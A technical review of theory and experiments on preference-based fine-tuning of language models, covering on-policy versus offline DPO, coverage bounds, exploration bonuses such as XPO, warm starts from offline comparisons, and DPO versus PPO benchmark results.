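The convergence theorem holds when the batch exceeds a threshold proportional to cov(R). After K rounds, the squared distance from the target is then at most the larger of two terms. One shrinks exponentially with K, and the other is roughly R²/n and depends only on the batch size. Leaving out constants and most logarithms, the number of labelled pairs needed to get within a distance ε is

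Offline, from the reference policy: at least cov(R) / ε²

On-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and cov(R) per round, for about log(R/ε) rounds.

If cov(R) is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the offline learner needs about a million pairs, while the on-policy learner needs four rounds of 10,000. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation in overhead, because the offline total multiplies cov(R) by 1/ε² and the on-policy total multiplies it only by a logarithm. But the on-policy total also contains R²/ε², so both totals grow as 1/ε² at very high accuracy. With these values of cov(R) and R, the saving can't exceed a factor of about 400.

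The best batch size also changes during training. To keep improving at a steady rate, the learner needs a number of pairs proportional to cov(ρ)/ρ². With cov(ρ) = e^(2ρ) again, this ratio is 45 at ρ = 3, 7 at ρ = 1 and 122 at ρ = 0.1. If coverage grows fast enough with distance, a learner can start with a large batch, use smaller batches next and finish with another large one. Kim and colleagues show that this schedule avoids the extra pairs needed when full-sized batches are repeated.

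The offline lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the reference policy's pairs, including methods that fit a reward model. One of its two constructions has one common arm and several rare ones. For example, ten rare arms might share 1 per cent of the reference probability, while the target gives all eleven arms about the same chance. About 98 in 100 reference pairs would then compare the common arm with itself. Kim and colleagues construct many possible targets that differ only by small changes to the rare arms' scores. They then use Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any method can pick the right hypothesis from limited information, to show that no method can reliably tell these targets apart using the few useful pairs.

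An on-policy learner can use its first batch to make the rare arms more common. By the time it reaches the target, about 91 in 100 pairs compare two different arms. It still needs enough informative pairs in the first batch, and these may be impossible to get if a good arm is extremely rare.

The lower bound describes the worst case, so learning from an ordinary starting policy may be much easier. The bound also applies only to pairs sampled from the reference policy. A dataset from another model has its own coverage, which could be better.

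The separation depends on new true labels in every round. If a fitted reward model provides the labels, the policy converges to that model's preferences instead. The theorem therefore doesn't explain gains in experiments where on-policy methods reuse old judgements. It also assumes that the target is in the policy class and that R is roughly 1/β, which keeps the true rewards bounded. Without the condition on R, the number of pairs required for on-policy DPO grows by a factor of e^(4βR), which is about 3,000 when β = 0.1 and R = 20.

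### Three arms again

The three-arm example, where C is the best but rarest response, shows both the benefit and the limit of repeated on-policy rounds. The table gives the average number of pairs out of 100.

| Policy that draws the pairs | Pairs containing C | Pairs comparing C with A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10 | 9.5 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 38 | 33 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | nearly 100 | 6 |

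These policies only stand in for successive rounds. A real run keeps β fixed and moves towards a single optimum.

If that optimum is the one at β = 0.5, coverage of it improves from about 3.6 under the reference policy to 1 as training proceeds. At β = 0.1, the reference policy's coverage is about 0.77. By this measure, its pairs are already more informative than the target's own, because the target nearly always draws C twice. Improving coverage would then bring little or no benefit.

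The theorem allows for this by requiring the target's responses to vary in every direction. Its batch threshold is inversely proportional to the smallest variance in any direction, which is 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 0.0009 at β = 0.1. So the guarantee becomes very weak when the target is almost deterministic, even if the reference policy covers it well.

With the same arms, a small batch could move training in the wrong direction. Ten pairs from the reference policy contain C only once on average, and about 36 per cent of such batches don't contain it at all. C loses about 30 per cent of its comparisons with other arms. If it loses the only one in a batch, DPO makes it rarer, and the next batch will probably contain even fewer comparisons that could correct the mistake. The learner also can't go back to the earlier pairs, because it has discarded them.

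### Adding pairs from an experimental design

Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers the target. It runs for two rounds and draws half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen before training.

The fixed distribution comes from G-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing measurements so that the least certain prediction is as accurate as possible. Preferences depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so the sampler first subtracts each prompt's average features from those of its responses. It finds a design over the responses to each prompt, then chooses how often to use each prompt. In the first round, the half of the data drawn from this distribution makes the estimate accurate enough across all responses to give the new policy good coverage. The second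 round can then use the policy's own responses to refine the estimate.

Each round needs about dR²/ε² pairs to get within ε of the target, with no factor for coverage or for the target's smallest variance. This theorem measures the error by its variance under the target, so mistakes about responses the target almost never gives count for little.

With three unrelated arms, the design draws each one a third of the time. Mixing the design equally with the reference policy raises the share of first-round pairs that compare C with another arm from 9.5% to 31%. This improvement is available before any training, which shows that well-chosen offline data can avoid the lower bound.

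Other samplers also reduce the number of extra samples needed when coverage is poor. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) also uses two rounds of mixed sampling, and coverage only adds to the total number of samples it needs. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) finds that without the second, online round, coverage multiplies the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* has a method that avoids dependence on coverage, but it needs about d rounds and a new exploration policy after each one.

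Kim and colleagues didn't test their designed sampler. It requires a separate design for every prompt, and listing all of a language model's possible responses is impractical. A diverse dataset might serve a similar purpose early in training. Sun et al. (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, propose that training benefits from diverse data in an early stage and from high-quality data in a later one.

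### Experiments on summaries and chat

All of the experiments in the paper use language models. None measures coverage or varies the number of new pairs per round, so the batch threshold remains untested. (The batch size of 128 in the experiments is the number of examples per training step.)

In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds, and in each round the current policy wrote two summaries of every post and a larger Pythia reward model labelled them. Offline DPO made five passes through the first round's pairs. GPT-5 mini compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's, and the team averaged the results over five runs. On-policy DPO achieved clearly higher win rates and reward scores, while offline DPO stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

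Both methods used the same labeller, but the on-policy runs had five times as many labelled pairs, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better coverage from that of more data. A closer test of the theorem, which compares learners with the same number of labels, would have given offline DPO five different batches from the starting model.

The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and a different reward model. It compared DPO with reward distillation methods, which train the policy to match differences in the reward model's scores instead of to predict the winner of each comparison. This removes label noise, and Kim and colleagues prove that the error can then fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until errors in the reward model limit further improvement.

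REBEL, an existing method of this kind, uses the previous round's policy as its reference policy, so each round applies the reward again. In the three-arm example, five exact rounds at β = 0.5 would produce the β = 0.1 optimum, raising C from 0.05 to 0.967. Kim and colleagues propose two alternatives. PDFR keeps the original reference policy and uses the reward model's win probabilities as labels. RDRC updates the reference policy but subtracts some of the reward that the policy has already learned.

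The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent. The starting model scored 32.0. The offline results are from three passes of DPO and PDFR and five of REBEL.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | not run | not run |
| PDFR | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | not run | not run |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
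| RDRC | not given | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

On-policy DPO finished 4.2 points ahead of offline DPO, or 2.4 points without the length correction. On-policy REBEL led offline REBEL by about ten points at its best, but this result is less convincing. The first on-policy round uses responses from the starting model, as offline REBEL does, yet it scored seven points higher than offline REBEL did after five passes. Much of the advantage may therefore come from training the offline version for too long. As in the summarisation experiment, the on-policy methods also received new labels in every round.

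REBEL's decline after the third round matches the prediction that it would eventually go too far, but the drop is only 0.9 points. In the first round, RDRC has nothing to subtract and should be the same as REBEL, yet their scores differ by 1.8 points. Unless another setting differed, variation between runs could explain both REBEL's decline and RDRC's small final lead.

On-policy DPO scored slightly higher than the starting model on all six tests of general ability, which included mathematics and factual knowledge. Offline DPO did better than on-policy DPO on three of them, scoring 57.2 per cent against 55.5 on TruthfulQA and 65.6 against 64.5 on ARC Challenge, and leading by only 0.01 points on MMLU. Scores didn't always rise from round to round. PDFR's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.6 to 77.0 per cent between its first and third rounds.

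## Whether on-policy sampling explores enough: two arms, and a warm start from offline data

Repeated on-policy rounds can build on a good response only after the policy has produced it. If the response is extremely rare, even a large first batch may miss it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call ordinary on-policy sampling "passive exploration", because the learner samples from its current policy without seeking out unfamiliar responses. They prove that passive exploration can fail in a bandit with only two arms. Their result is compatible with that of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, which seems to prove the opposite, that a learner with a KL penalty needs no deliberate exploration. The two results differ mainly in how strong a penalty they assume.

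### A better arm that almost never appears

The bandit has no prompts and two arms, a common one with reward 0.5 and a rare one with reward 1. The reference policy picks the rare arm with probability p = e^(−c/β), where c is at most 1/8. In each round, online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, gets a true label for the pair, adds it to the earlier pairs, and picks the policy with the lowest DPO loss on all of them. It chooses between only two policies, the reference policy and the optimum of the penalised objective.

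A pair that contains the common arm twice has a DPO loss of log 2 under every policy. While the data contain only such pairs, the two policies have equal loss, so the learner can keep the reference policy. (Gradient descent would also keep it, because these pairs have a gradient of zero.) The next pair then comes from the same policy and has the same small chance of containing the rare arm.

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail for any β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087. For each such β, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability (about 37 per cent in their proof), every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 short of the best penalised objective. Offline DPO also fails in the same construction.

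At β = 0.0125 and c = 1/8, the rare arm has a probability of e^(−10), or about 0.000045. A pair contains it with a probability of about 0.00009, so the first such pair is expected after about 11,000 pairs. The optimal policy would choose this arm nearly every time and score 0.875 after the penalty, while the reference policy scores 0.5. The learner still keeps the reference policy if the rare arm loses its first comparison with the common one, which happens 38 per cent of the time.

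Rarity alone doesn't cause this failure. In Tajwar and colleagues' hundred-token bandit, the best responses were far rarer, yet on-policy IPO still learned a good policy because it could improve in stages. The two-arm bandit has no intermediate responses, and sampling the common arm gives no sign that the other one is better.

### Adding optimism to the DPO loss

A standard remedy in bandit theory is optimism: the learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that still fits its data. If that view is right, it earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the new data will correct it. Xie and colleagues build this principle into DPO with an algorithm called XPO. It draws one response from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy, then minimises

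Σ L_DPO + α Σ log π(ỹ),

where both sums run over all the pairs so far and α sets the strength of the bonus. The second term makes the reference policy's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for others.

The reason this counts as optimism lies in DPO's formula for the reward. For the optimal policy,

β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V,

where V is the best achievable value of the penalised objective. If a response has a known reward, a policy that makes it less likely implies a higher V, and so implies that something better exists elsewhere. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the bonus favours the one with the highest implied V.

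In the two-arm example, the first pair will almost certainly contain the common arm twice, so the DPO loss can't separate the reference policy from the optimal one. But the log-probability of the common arm is about −0.00005 under the reference policy and −30 under the optimal policy, so with any positive α, the algorithm selects the optimal policy after one round.

Exploration is this easy only because the learner has one alternative to the reference policy, and that alternative is the right one. With a thousand equally rare arms, only one of them good, an optimistic learner might have to try most of them. If each arm also had its own score, the bonus could keep pushing the common arm's probability towards zero, so the theory requires a limit on the log-ratios of all policies.

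XPO's guarantee depends on a quantity called coverability, C_cov. This is the smallest number for which a single data distribution could give every response at least 1/C_cov of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. It is at most 2 for two arms, even when the optimum makes the rare arm 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the shortfall of the best policy after T rounds is at most

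(V_max + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log(number of policies) / T),

where R is the largest possible reward and V_max/β is the limit on the log-ratios. The bound contains no exponential in 1/β. But C_cov can be as large as the number of possible responses, so for a language model the guarantee is useful only if the policies in the class have a lot in common.

The factor e^(2R) is another weakness. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains it by noting that two responses of different quality can have nearly the same chance of beating a much worse one. For example, responses with rewards of 8 and 9 beat a response with a reward of 0 in 99.97 and 99.99 per cent of comparisons. Telling them apart this way would take a huge number of comparisons, whereas the better one wins 73 per cent of direct comparisons between the two. The paper presents an online algorithm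 that avoids the exponential factor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) changes how the learner samples pairs and obtains a regret bound that is polynomial in all the parameters of its model.

Drawing one response from a weak reference policy can therefore waste comparisons, but Xie and colleagues justify it by saying that drawing both from the current policy can make exploration fail at small β, even if the reference policy covers the responses well. In the two-arm bandit, a policy that nearly always chose one arm would mostly compare that arm with itself.

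### When the KL penalty makes a bonus unnecessary

The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* is XPO without the optimism. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and gets a true label for the pair. It then fits a reward function to all the pairs so far and moves to the exact optimum of the penalised objective for that reward. The algorithm is greedy in that it treats its current reward estimate as correct.

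Theorists measure such a learner by its regret, the sum of its shortfalls over all rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

e^(1/β) · d · log(N · T / δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and d measures how often a new pair can still be surprising given the earlier ones. Regret that grows only as log T is very low. Without a KL penalty, the usual lower bound in bandit theory grows as √T, and a greedy learner can do much worse if a few unlucky results make it abandon the best arm for good.

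The KL penalty prevents this because the optimal policy for any reward between 0 and 1 gives each response at least e^(−1/β) and at most e^(1/β) times its reference probability. In the three-arm example, with C at 0.05 under the reference policy and β = 0.5, C's probability can't fall below about 0.007, however badly the learner underestimates C's reward. The learner therefore keeps sampling C and can correct its estimate.

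The penalty also limits the effect of small errors in the estimated reward. An error of size e lowers the objective by only about e²/β. The typical error shrinks as 1/√t after t rounds, so the loss in round t shrinks as 1/t, and the total loss over T rounds grows as log T.

Both results can be true because the greedy bound contains the exponential in 1/β that XPO avoids. The table keeps the rare arm's reference probability at e^(−10) and changes only the penalty. Sampling from the reference policy therefore takes about 11,000 pairs to produce the first one containing the rare arm, whatever the penalty.

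| β | Optimum's probability for the rare arm | Loss per round from never finding it | Factor e^(1/β) in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.000007 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.0006 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.025 | nearly 1 | 0.25 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.0125 | nearly 1 | 0.375 | 6 × 10³⁴ |

With a strong penalty, even the optimal policy hardly uses the rare arm, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. Finding the arm matters a great deal when the penalty is weak, but the greedy bound is then too large to give a useful guarantee. At β = 0.0125, for example, a learner stuck on the reference policy for 11,000 rounds accumulates a regret of about 4,100, far below the bound.

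The same two arms could also stall the greedy algorithm. Until the rare arm appears, every reward function fits the data equally well, including one that gives both arms the same reward and so leaves the policy unchanged. Greedy sampling therefore can't avoid some exponential dependence on 1/β, unless it happens to break ties in favour of the rare arm.

Language-model training is often closer to the weak-penalty end. In Feng and colleagues' online PILAF experiments, which used β = 0.1, ordinary on-policy sampling ended with a KL divergence of 21.5 from the reference policy. With this β, the optimal policy for rewards between 0 and 1 would have a divergence of at most 10.

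The greedy result also isn't evidence that on-policy data is better than offline data. A companion theorem covers a learner that fits a reward once, to a fixed dataset. When the pairs come from the reference policy, this learner's shortfall shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of pairs, while the online learner's average shortfall shrinks as (log T)/T. By these bounds, collecting new responses doesn't improve the rate. But the offline bound has a factor of at least e^(2/β), so it too is useful only when the penalty is strong.

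The paper's simulations used six actions, random contexts and five-dimensional vectors. They covered preferences with an underlying reward (Bradley–Terry) and without one (general). With Bradley–Terry preferences, the optimistic learners added a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5 times a measure of uncertainty to each action's estimated reward. With general preferences, they chose the second response by a small tournament among samples from the current policy. Greedy and optimistic learners improved at very similar rates, although the greedy learner's total regret became slightly higher over time.

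These simulations set β to 1, which makes exploration easy. If the reference policy chose each of the six actions equally often, the optimal policy for any rewards between 0 and 1 would give each action a probability between 7 and 35 per cent. A greedy learner would then try every action regularly without any added exploration. Repeating the comparison at β = 0.05, with one good action that the reference policy rarely chooses, would test the disagreement directly.

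### Starting from offline comparisons

Old comparisons can also guide exploration by showing a learner which arms are worth trying. In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) study a learner that starts with a fixed set of comparisons and then chooses one arm per round. The online feedback is a noisy numerical reward, unlike in the other bandits. They imagine this reward coming from a reward model that scores new responses, or from a single user whose tastes differ from those of the people who labelled the old data.

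Each arm has d features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. The rater who labelled the offline pairs has weights w, which may differ from θ, and prefers arm a to arm a′ with probability

σ(b · (w·a − w·a′)).

Two numbers describe the rater's competence. The first is b, or "deliberateness", which determines how consistently the rater picks the arm that seems better. (Agnihotri and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If one arm seems better by 0.3, the rater picks it 95 per cent of the time at b = 10, 82 per cent at b = 5 and half the time at b = 0. The second is λ, or "knowledgeability". Each of the rater's weights has a random error with a standard deviation of 1/λ, so a typical error at λ = 100 is 0.01.

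More data can correct for low deliberateness, because a rater's inconsistent choices average out over many comparisons. It can't correct for low knowledgeability, because the same mistaken weights affect every comparison. The learner can discover that the rater was wrong only from the online rewards.

The algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling:

1. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it with the offline comparisons, taking the rater's competence into account.
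2. In each round, it draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and chooses the arm that would be best if they were correct.
3. It observes the reward, updates the distribution and repeats.

An arm with an uncertain reward looks best in some draws, so the learner tries it occasionally. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike and the learner settles on one arm.

This kind of exploration doesn't depend on how often a reference policy would choose an arm. In the two-arm example, suppose the learner knows the common arm's reward is 0.5 and considers any reward between 0 and 1 equally likely for the rare arm. It would choose the rare arm in about half of its first draws. But the learner has to compare sampled rewards for all the arms, and a language model has far too many possible responses for that.

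Step 1 has no simple exact solution, so the experiments approximate it. In each round, the learner finds the weights that minimise a loss with three parts: the squared error on the online rewards, the logistic loss on the offline comparisons, and a prior term that includes (λ²/2)‖θ − w‖². The learner adds random noise to the rewards, ignores each offline comparison with probability one half, and shifts the prior at random. This randomness makes the solution behave roughly like a draw from the true distribution.

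The term (λ²/2)‖θ − w‖² keeps the learner's weights close to the rater's, and a larger λ keeps them closer. At λ = 100, a difference of 0.1 in one weight adds 50 to the loss, so the learner moves away from the rater's weights only when the online rewards are strong evidence against them. At λ = 1, the same difference adds only 0.005.

### How much a few comparisons are worth

Agnihotri and colleagues first derive how many comparisons would identify the best arm. For two arms and a rater with the correct weights, if neither arm is favoured in advance, their formula for 95 per cent certainty becomes

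ln(19) / (b × reward gap).

With a gap of 0.3, this gives about one comparison at b = 10 and ten at b = 1. The second number is much too low because the proof counts every comparison as a win for the better arm, which wins only 57 per cent of them at b = 1. The learner needs ten more wins than losses, which takes about 67 comparisons on average.

They then prove a bound on regret, which here means the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. The bound falls as the offline dataset grows and the rater becomes more competent. With a very large dataset from a nearly perfect rater, the regret stays constant however long the online phase lasts.

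The experiments used ten arms with four features, 20 offline comparisons and 100 online rounds by default, with λ = 100 and b = 10, and averaged results over five runs. Regret fell as the number of offline comparisons, λ or b increased. Agnihotri and colleagues report that, with a "mediocre" rater (b = 5), as few as five comparisons reduced regret by 25 to 50 per cent.

They also varied the number of features and the correlation between arms. The table gives total regret, with the spread for the warm start. Neither of the other two methods uses the offline data, and LinTS is another form of posterior sampling.

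| Features | Correlation | Posterior sampling | LinTS | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 ± 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 34.0 ± 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 34.1 ± 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 34.8 ± 2.9 |

The warm start reduced regret by 44 to 46 per cent compared with posterior sampling alone, and by 39 to 42 per cent compared with LinTS. Reductions this large from so little data are plausible because the learner estimates only a few weights, and every comparison provides information about all ten arms.

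The learner with the warm start also has more information than the other learners, so the table can't show that its advantage comes from modelling competence. Another baseline, Hybrid-DPO, does use the offline pairs. It trains a policy with DPO, converts it into estimated rewards, and then updates these online while choosing a random arm 16 per cent of the time. The warm-started learner did better, but Hybrid-DPO is a weak baseline because it never stops making random choices, so it keeps losing reward even after it has found the best arm.

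### Poor raters and wrong assumptions

The experiments test three ways in which the learner's picture of the rater can be wrong:

- The rater always picks the arm that seems better, although the learner expects random errors.
- The learner assumes the wrong value for λ or b, when the true values are λ = 1,000 or b = 10.
- The learner doesn't know b and estimates it from the offline data.

The warm start still beat the baselines in all three cases. Its regret rose as the assumed values moved further from the true ones, which is the best evidence that an accurate model of competence is useful in itself. Performance was also somewhat worse when b was estimated than when it was known.

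None of these tests includes the most dangerous mistake, trusting a rater who has the wrong weights. A rater who never makes random errors is more reliable than the learner expects. With a true λ of 1,000, the rater's weights are off by only about 0.001, so too much trust does no harm, and the test mainly shows how too little trust hurts the learner. Agnihotri and colleagues did vary the true λ in their main experiments and found that regret rose as λ fell, but in those experiments the learner knew its value. If a developer overestimated λ, the learner could spend many rounds on the rater's favourite arm instead of the user's.

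Estimating competence from the data is also harder than the experiment suggests. One of the two estimators fits b by maximum likelihood. The other assumes that a competent expert's data concentrate on a few arms, and sets b to a tuned constant divided by the entropy of the arms in the dataset. But the offline arms come from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the rater. Unless the estimator counts only winning arms, the entropy contains no information about b, and any success must come from the tuned constant. Neither method estimates λ, which the experimenters set to 10,000 for this test.

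In a version described in an appendix, the learner can also request a new comparison. When the two highest sampled rewards are close, it can accept a fixed penalty to ask the rater which of those two arms is better before choosing. Agnihotri and colleagues present only preliminary results for this version and leave the rule for what counts as close to later work.

### Exploration bonuses in language models

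Xie and colleagues tested XPO on Llama-3-8B over three iterations, using a preference model to label two responses per prompt. The comparison run differed only in that α was zero, which makes it ordinary iterative DPO. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are length-corrected.

| Iteration | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
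| Start | 9.08 | 9.08 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 73.46 | 73.46 |
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.79 | 76.57 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.10 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

XPO scored 2.0 points higher on AlpacaEval and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. It also avoided DPO's drop in mathematics (GSM8K). An earlier model, trained by the same general procedure but on the best and worst of eight responses, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. XPO came close to it or beat it with a quarter as many generated responses.

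The evidence for the bonus itself is weak. Xie and colleagues warn that chat scores can vary by three or four points between training runs that differ only in random seed, which is more than XPO's lead. DPO also scored slightly higher than XPO on all four additional tests in their appendix, including TruthfulQA (61.8 against 59.7).

The small size of the bonus is another reason for doubt. The XPO experiments used β = 0.1 and set α to 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss weights each response's log-probability by β/2, or 0.05. Unless the code scales the two terms differently, the first iteration's bonus was 5,000 times weaker. XPO's largest gain after the first iteration came in the third, which had no bonus, although the responses in that iteration came from a policy that earlier bonuses had influenced.

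The implementation also drew both responses from the current policy, whereas the main algorithm takes one from the reference policy. After the first iteration, the bonus therefore lowers the probability of the latest policy's responses, which pushes the learner away from whatever it has just learned, good or bad, rather than from the reference policy's familiar behaviour.

At about the same time, two other teams proposed similar bonuses for DPO, called SELM and VPO. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such methods as different ways of adding a term α · G(π) to the training objective, where G(π) rewards exploration. It measures performance by preference regret, which later work adopted to avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range.

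*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) compares its own bonus with SELM, XPO and VPO under one iterative training procedure, so that only the bonus changes. The experiments start from Llama-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and run three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts. The evaluation uses average reward over 64 responses to each held-out prompt, AlpacaEval 2.0, and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One baseline, called "Failed Exploratory Bonus", removes the approximations and adaptations that earlier methods made to their bonuses. This is a useful control because the bonus in the code can differ from the one in the theorem, as it does in XPO's implementation. Sampling 64 responses per prompt gives a precise score for each trained model, but repeated training runs are needed to tell whether a two-point lead is larger than the difference between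 seeds.

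## What the bandits isolate and what they leave out

Repeated training runs can show whether a two-point lead is real, but not what caused it. The table compares what the experimenters varied and held fixed in each main bandit experiment. "Only through labels" means that the learner receives comparisons generated by the true reward but never the reward itself.

| Bandit | What varies | What stays fixed | True reward in training? | Policy class | Outcome measured |
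|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues, staleness | Age of the samples | Loss | Yes | Small transformer | Average reward per update |
| Tajwar and colleagues, offline losses | Loss | Ten reference responses per prompt | Yes | Small transformer | Average reward and KL divergence |
| Arnal and colleagues | Baseline in the loss | How often samples are new | Yes | One score per arm | Average reward |
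| Li and colleagues | Source of responses, number of prompts | Labelled pairs | No, a fitted one | Linear or neural | Shortfall in average reward |
| Xu, Fu and colleagues | DPO or PPO | Incomplete set of comparisons | No, a fitted one | Small neural network | Probability of uncovered responses |
| Song and colleagues | Whether arms share features | Half of the arms missing from the data | Only through labels | Linear, or one score per arm | Probability of unseen arms |
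| Shi and colleagues | Sampler | DPO loss | Through exact or noisy win probabilities | One score per arm | Error in reward gaps per update |
| Kim and colleagues (theory only) | Coverage, as the policy draws new pairs | Loss and reference policy | Only through labels | Linear | Labelled pairs needed |
| Xie and colleagues (theory only) | Exploration bonus | Two arms | Only through labels | Two candidate policies | Shortfall in the penalised objective |
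| Agnihotri and colleagues | Offline comparisons, rater's competence | Number of online rounds | Yes, with noise | Linear | Regret |

### Where the results agree and where they only seem to conflict

The bandit results are most consistent on when the source of the data matters, which is when good responses are rare in that data. The staleness experiment under R₁, Kim and colleagues' lower bound on offline labels, and Xie and colleagues' two-arm bandit all fit this pattern. But a well-designed fixed distribution also avoids the lower bound, so useful pairs don't have to be sampled from the current policy.

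Some results seem contradictory because they measure different things. Shi and colleagues count gradient updates and put offline and on-policy DPO in the same class, while Kim and colleagues count labels and find that on-policy DPO can need far fewer. Shi and colleagues use exact win probabilities, which no finite number of labels could supply, and reach an error of 0.01 in at most nine updates with the uniform sampler and four with the policy-guided one. Kim and colleagues instead assume that every round finds the exact minimum of the loss, however many updates that takes, so a learner could need far fewer labels without needing fewer updates.

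Batch size is another example. Xu, Fu and colleagues found that larger batches improved PPO on programming problems at every level of difficulty, but Tajwar and colleagues found that they made PPO worse on two length tasks. In the length tasks, the minibatch size stayed the same, so a larger batch only made the samples older. If each update also uses more responses, the gradient becomes less noisy. Reducing this noise probably matters more for programming, where the reward was 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise.

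The ranking of two methods can reverse depending on whether they are compared by reward or by the penalised objective. In the PILAF experiments, ordinary on-policy sampling earned more reward than choosing the best and worst of eight responses, but did worse after subtracting the KL penalty. Comparing methods by speed can also give a different result from comparing them by final reward, as it did for offline and on-policy DPO on Min Length.

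### What changes at once in a language-model comparison

Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons between an assistant's responses. A separate reward model gave the fine-tuned starting model an average score of 0.532. DPO raised it to 0.611, iterative DPO to 0.678 and PPO to 0.718. The scores rise as the methods use more on-policy data, but the methods also differ in several other ways.

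Iterative DPO uses the same loss as ordinary DPO, but the model writes its own responses and a reward model, instead of people, labels them. These responses were probably also better than the dataset's. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's output over the dataset's preferred response in 55 per cent of comparisons and the dataset's response in 24 per cent. Iterative DPO also needs extra computation to generate and label the new pairs. Switching from iterative DPO to PPO changes the loss, makes the samples newer and adds another set of settings to tune.

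Tuning alone can determine which method performs best. The next table shows the percentage of programming problems from the APPS dataset that the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved within five attempts.

| Training | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 4.6 |
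| Also with larger batches | 42.3 | 7.5 |
| Also with a moving reference policy | 44.4 | 9.1 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the signal that measures how much better or worse a response was than expected. The moving reference policy slowly follows the policy in training, which loosens the KL penalty. On introductory problems, basic PPO scored 16 points below iterative DPO, but PPO with all three changes scored 10 points above it. On HH-RLHF, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even basic PPO beat both versions of DPO. A poorly tuned method can therefore do well on one task and badly on another.

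### Separating the parts at a larger scale

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tried to measure these influences separately. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding, safety and truthfulness, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

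| What changed | Comparison | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Best of 14 datasets against the worst, both with DPO | +9.5 |
| Algorithm | PPO against DPO, average over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model | 70 billion parameters against 13 billion, both trained on UltraFeedback | +0.6 |
| Prompts for PPO | Mathematics and coding prompts mixed in, with the larger reward model | −0.4 |

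Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm. The ranking is plausible, but the sizes of the effects depend on which options they tried. Two datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, sharply lowered the safety score. Without them, the range across datasets shrinks from 9.5 to 4.8 points. The datasets also differ in size, who wrote the responses and who labelled them.

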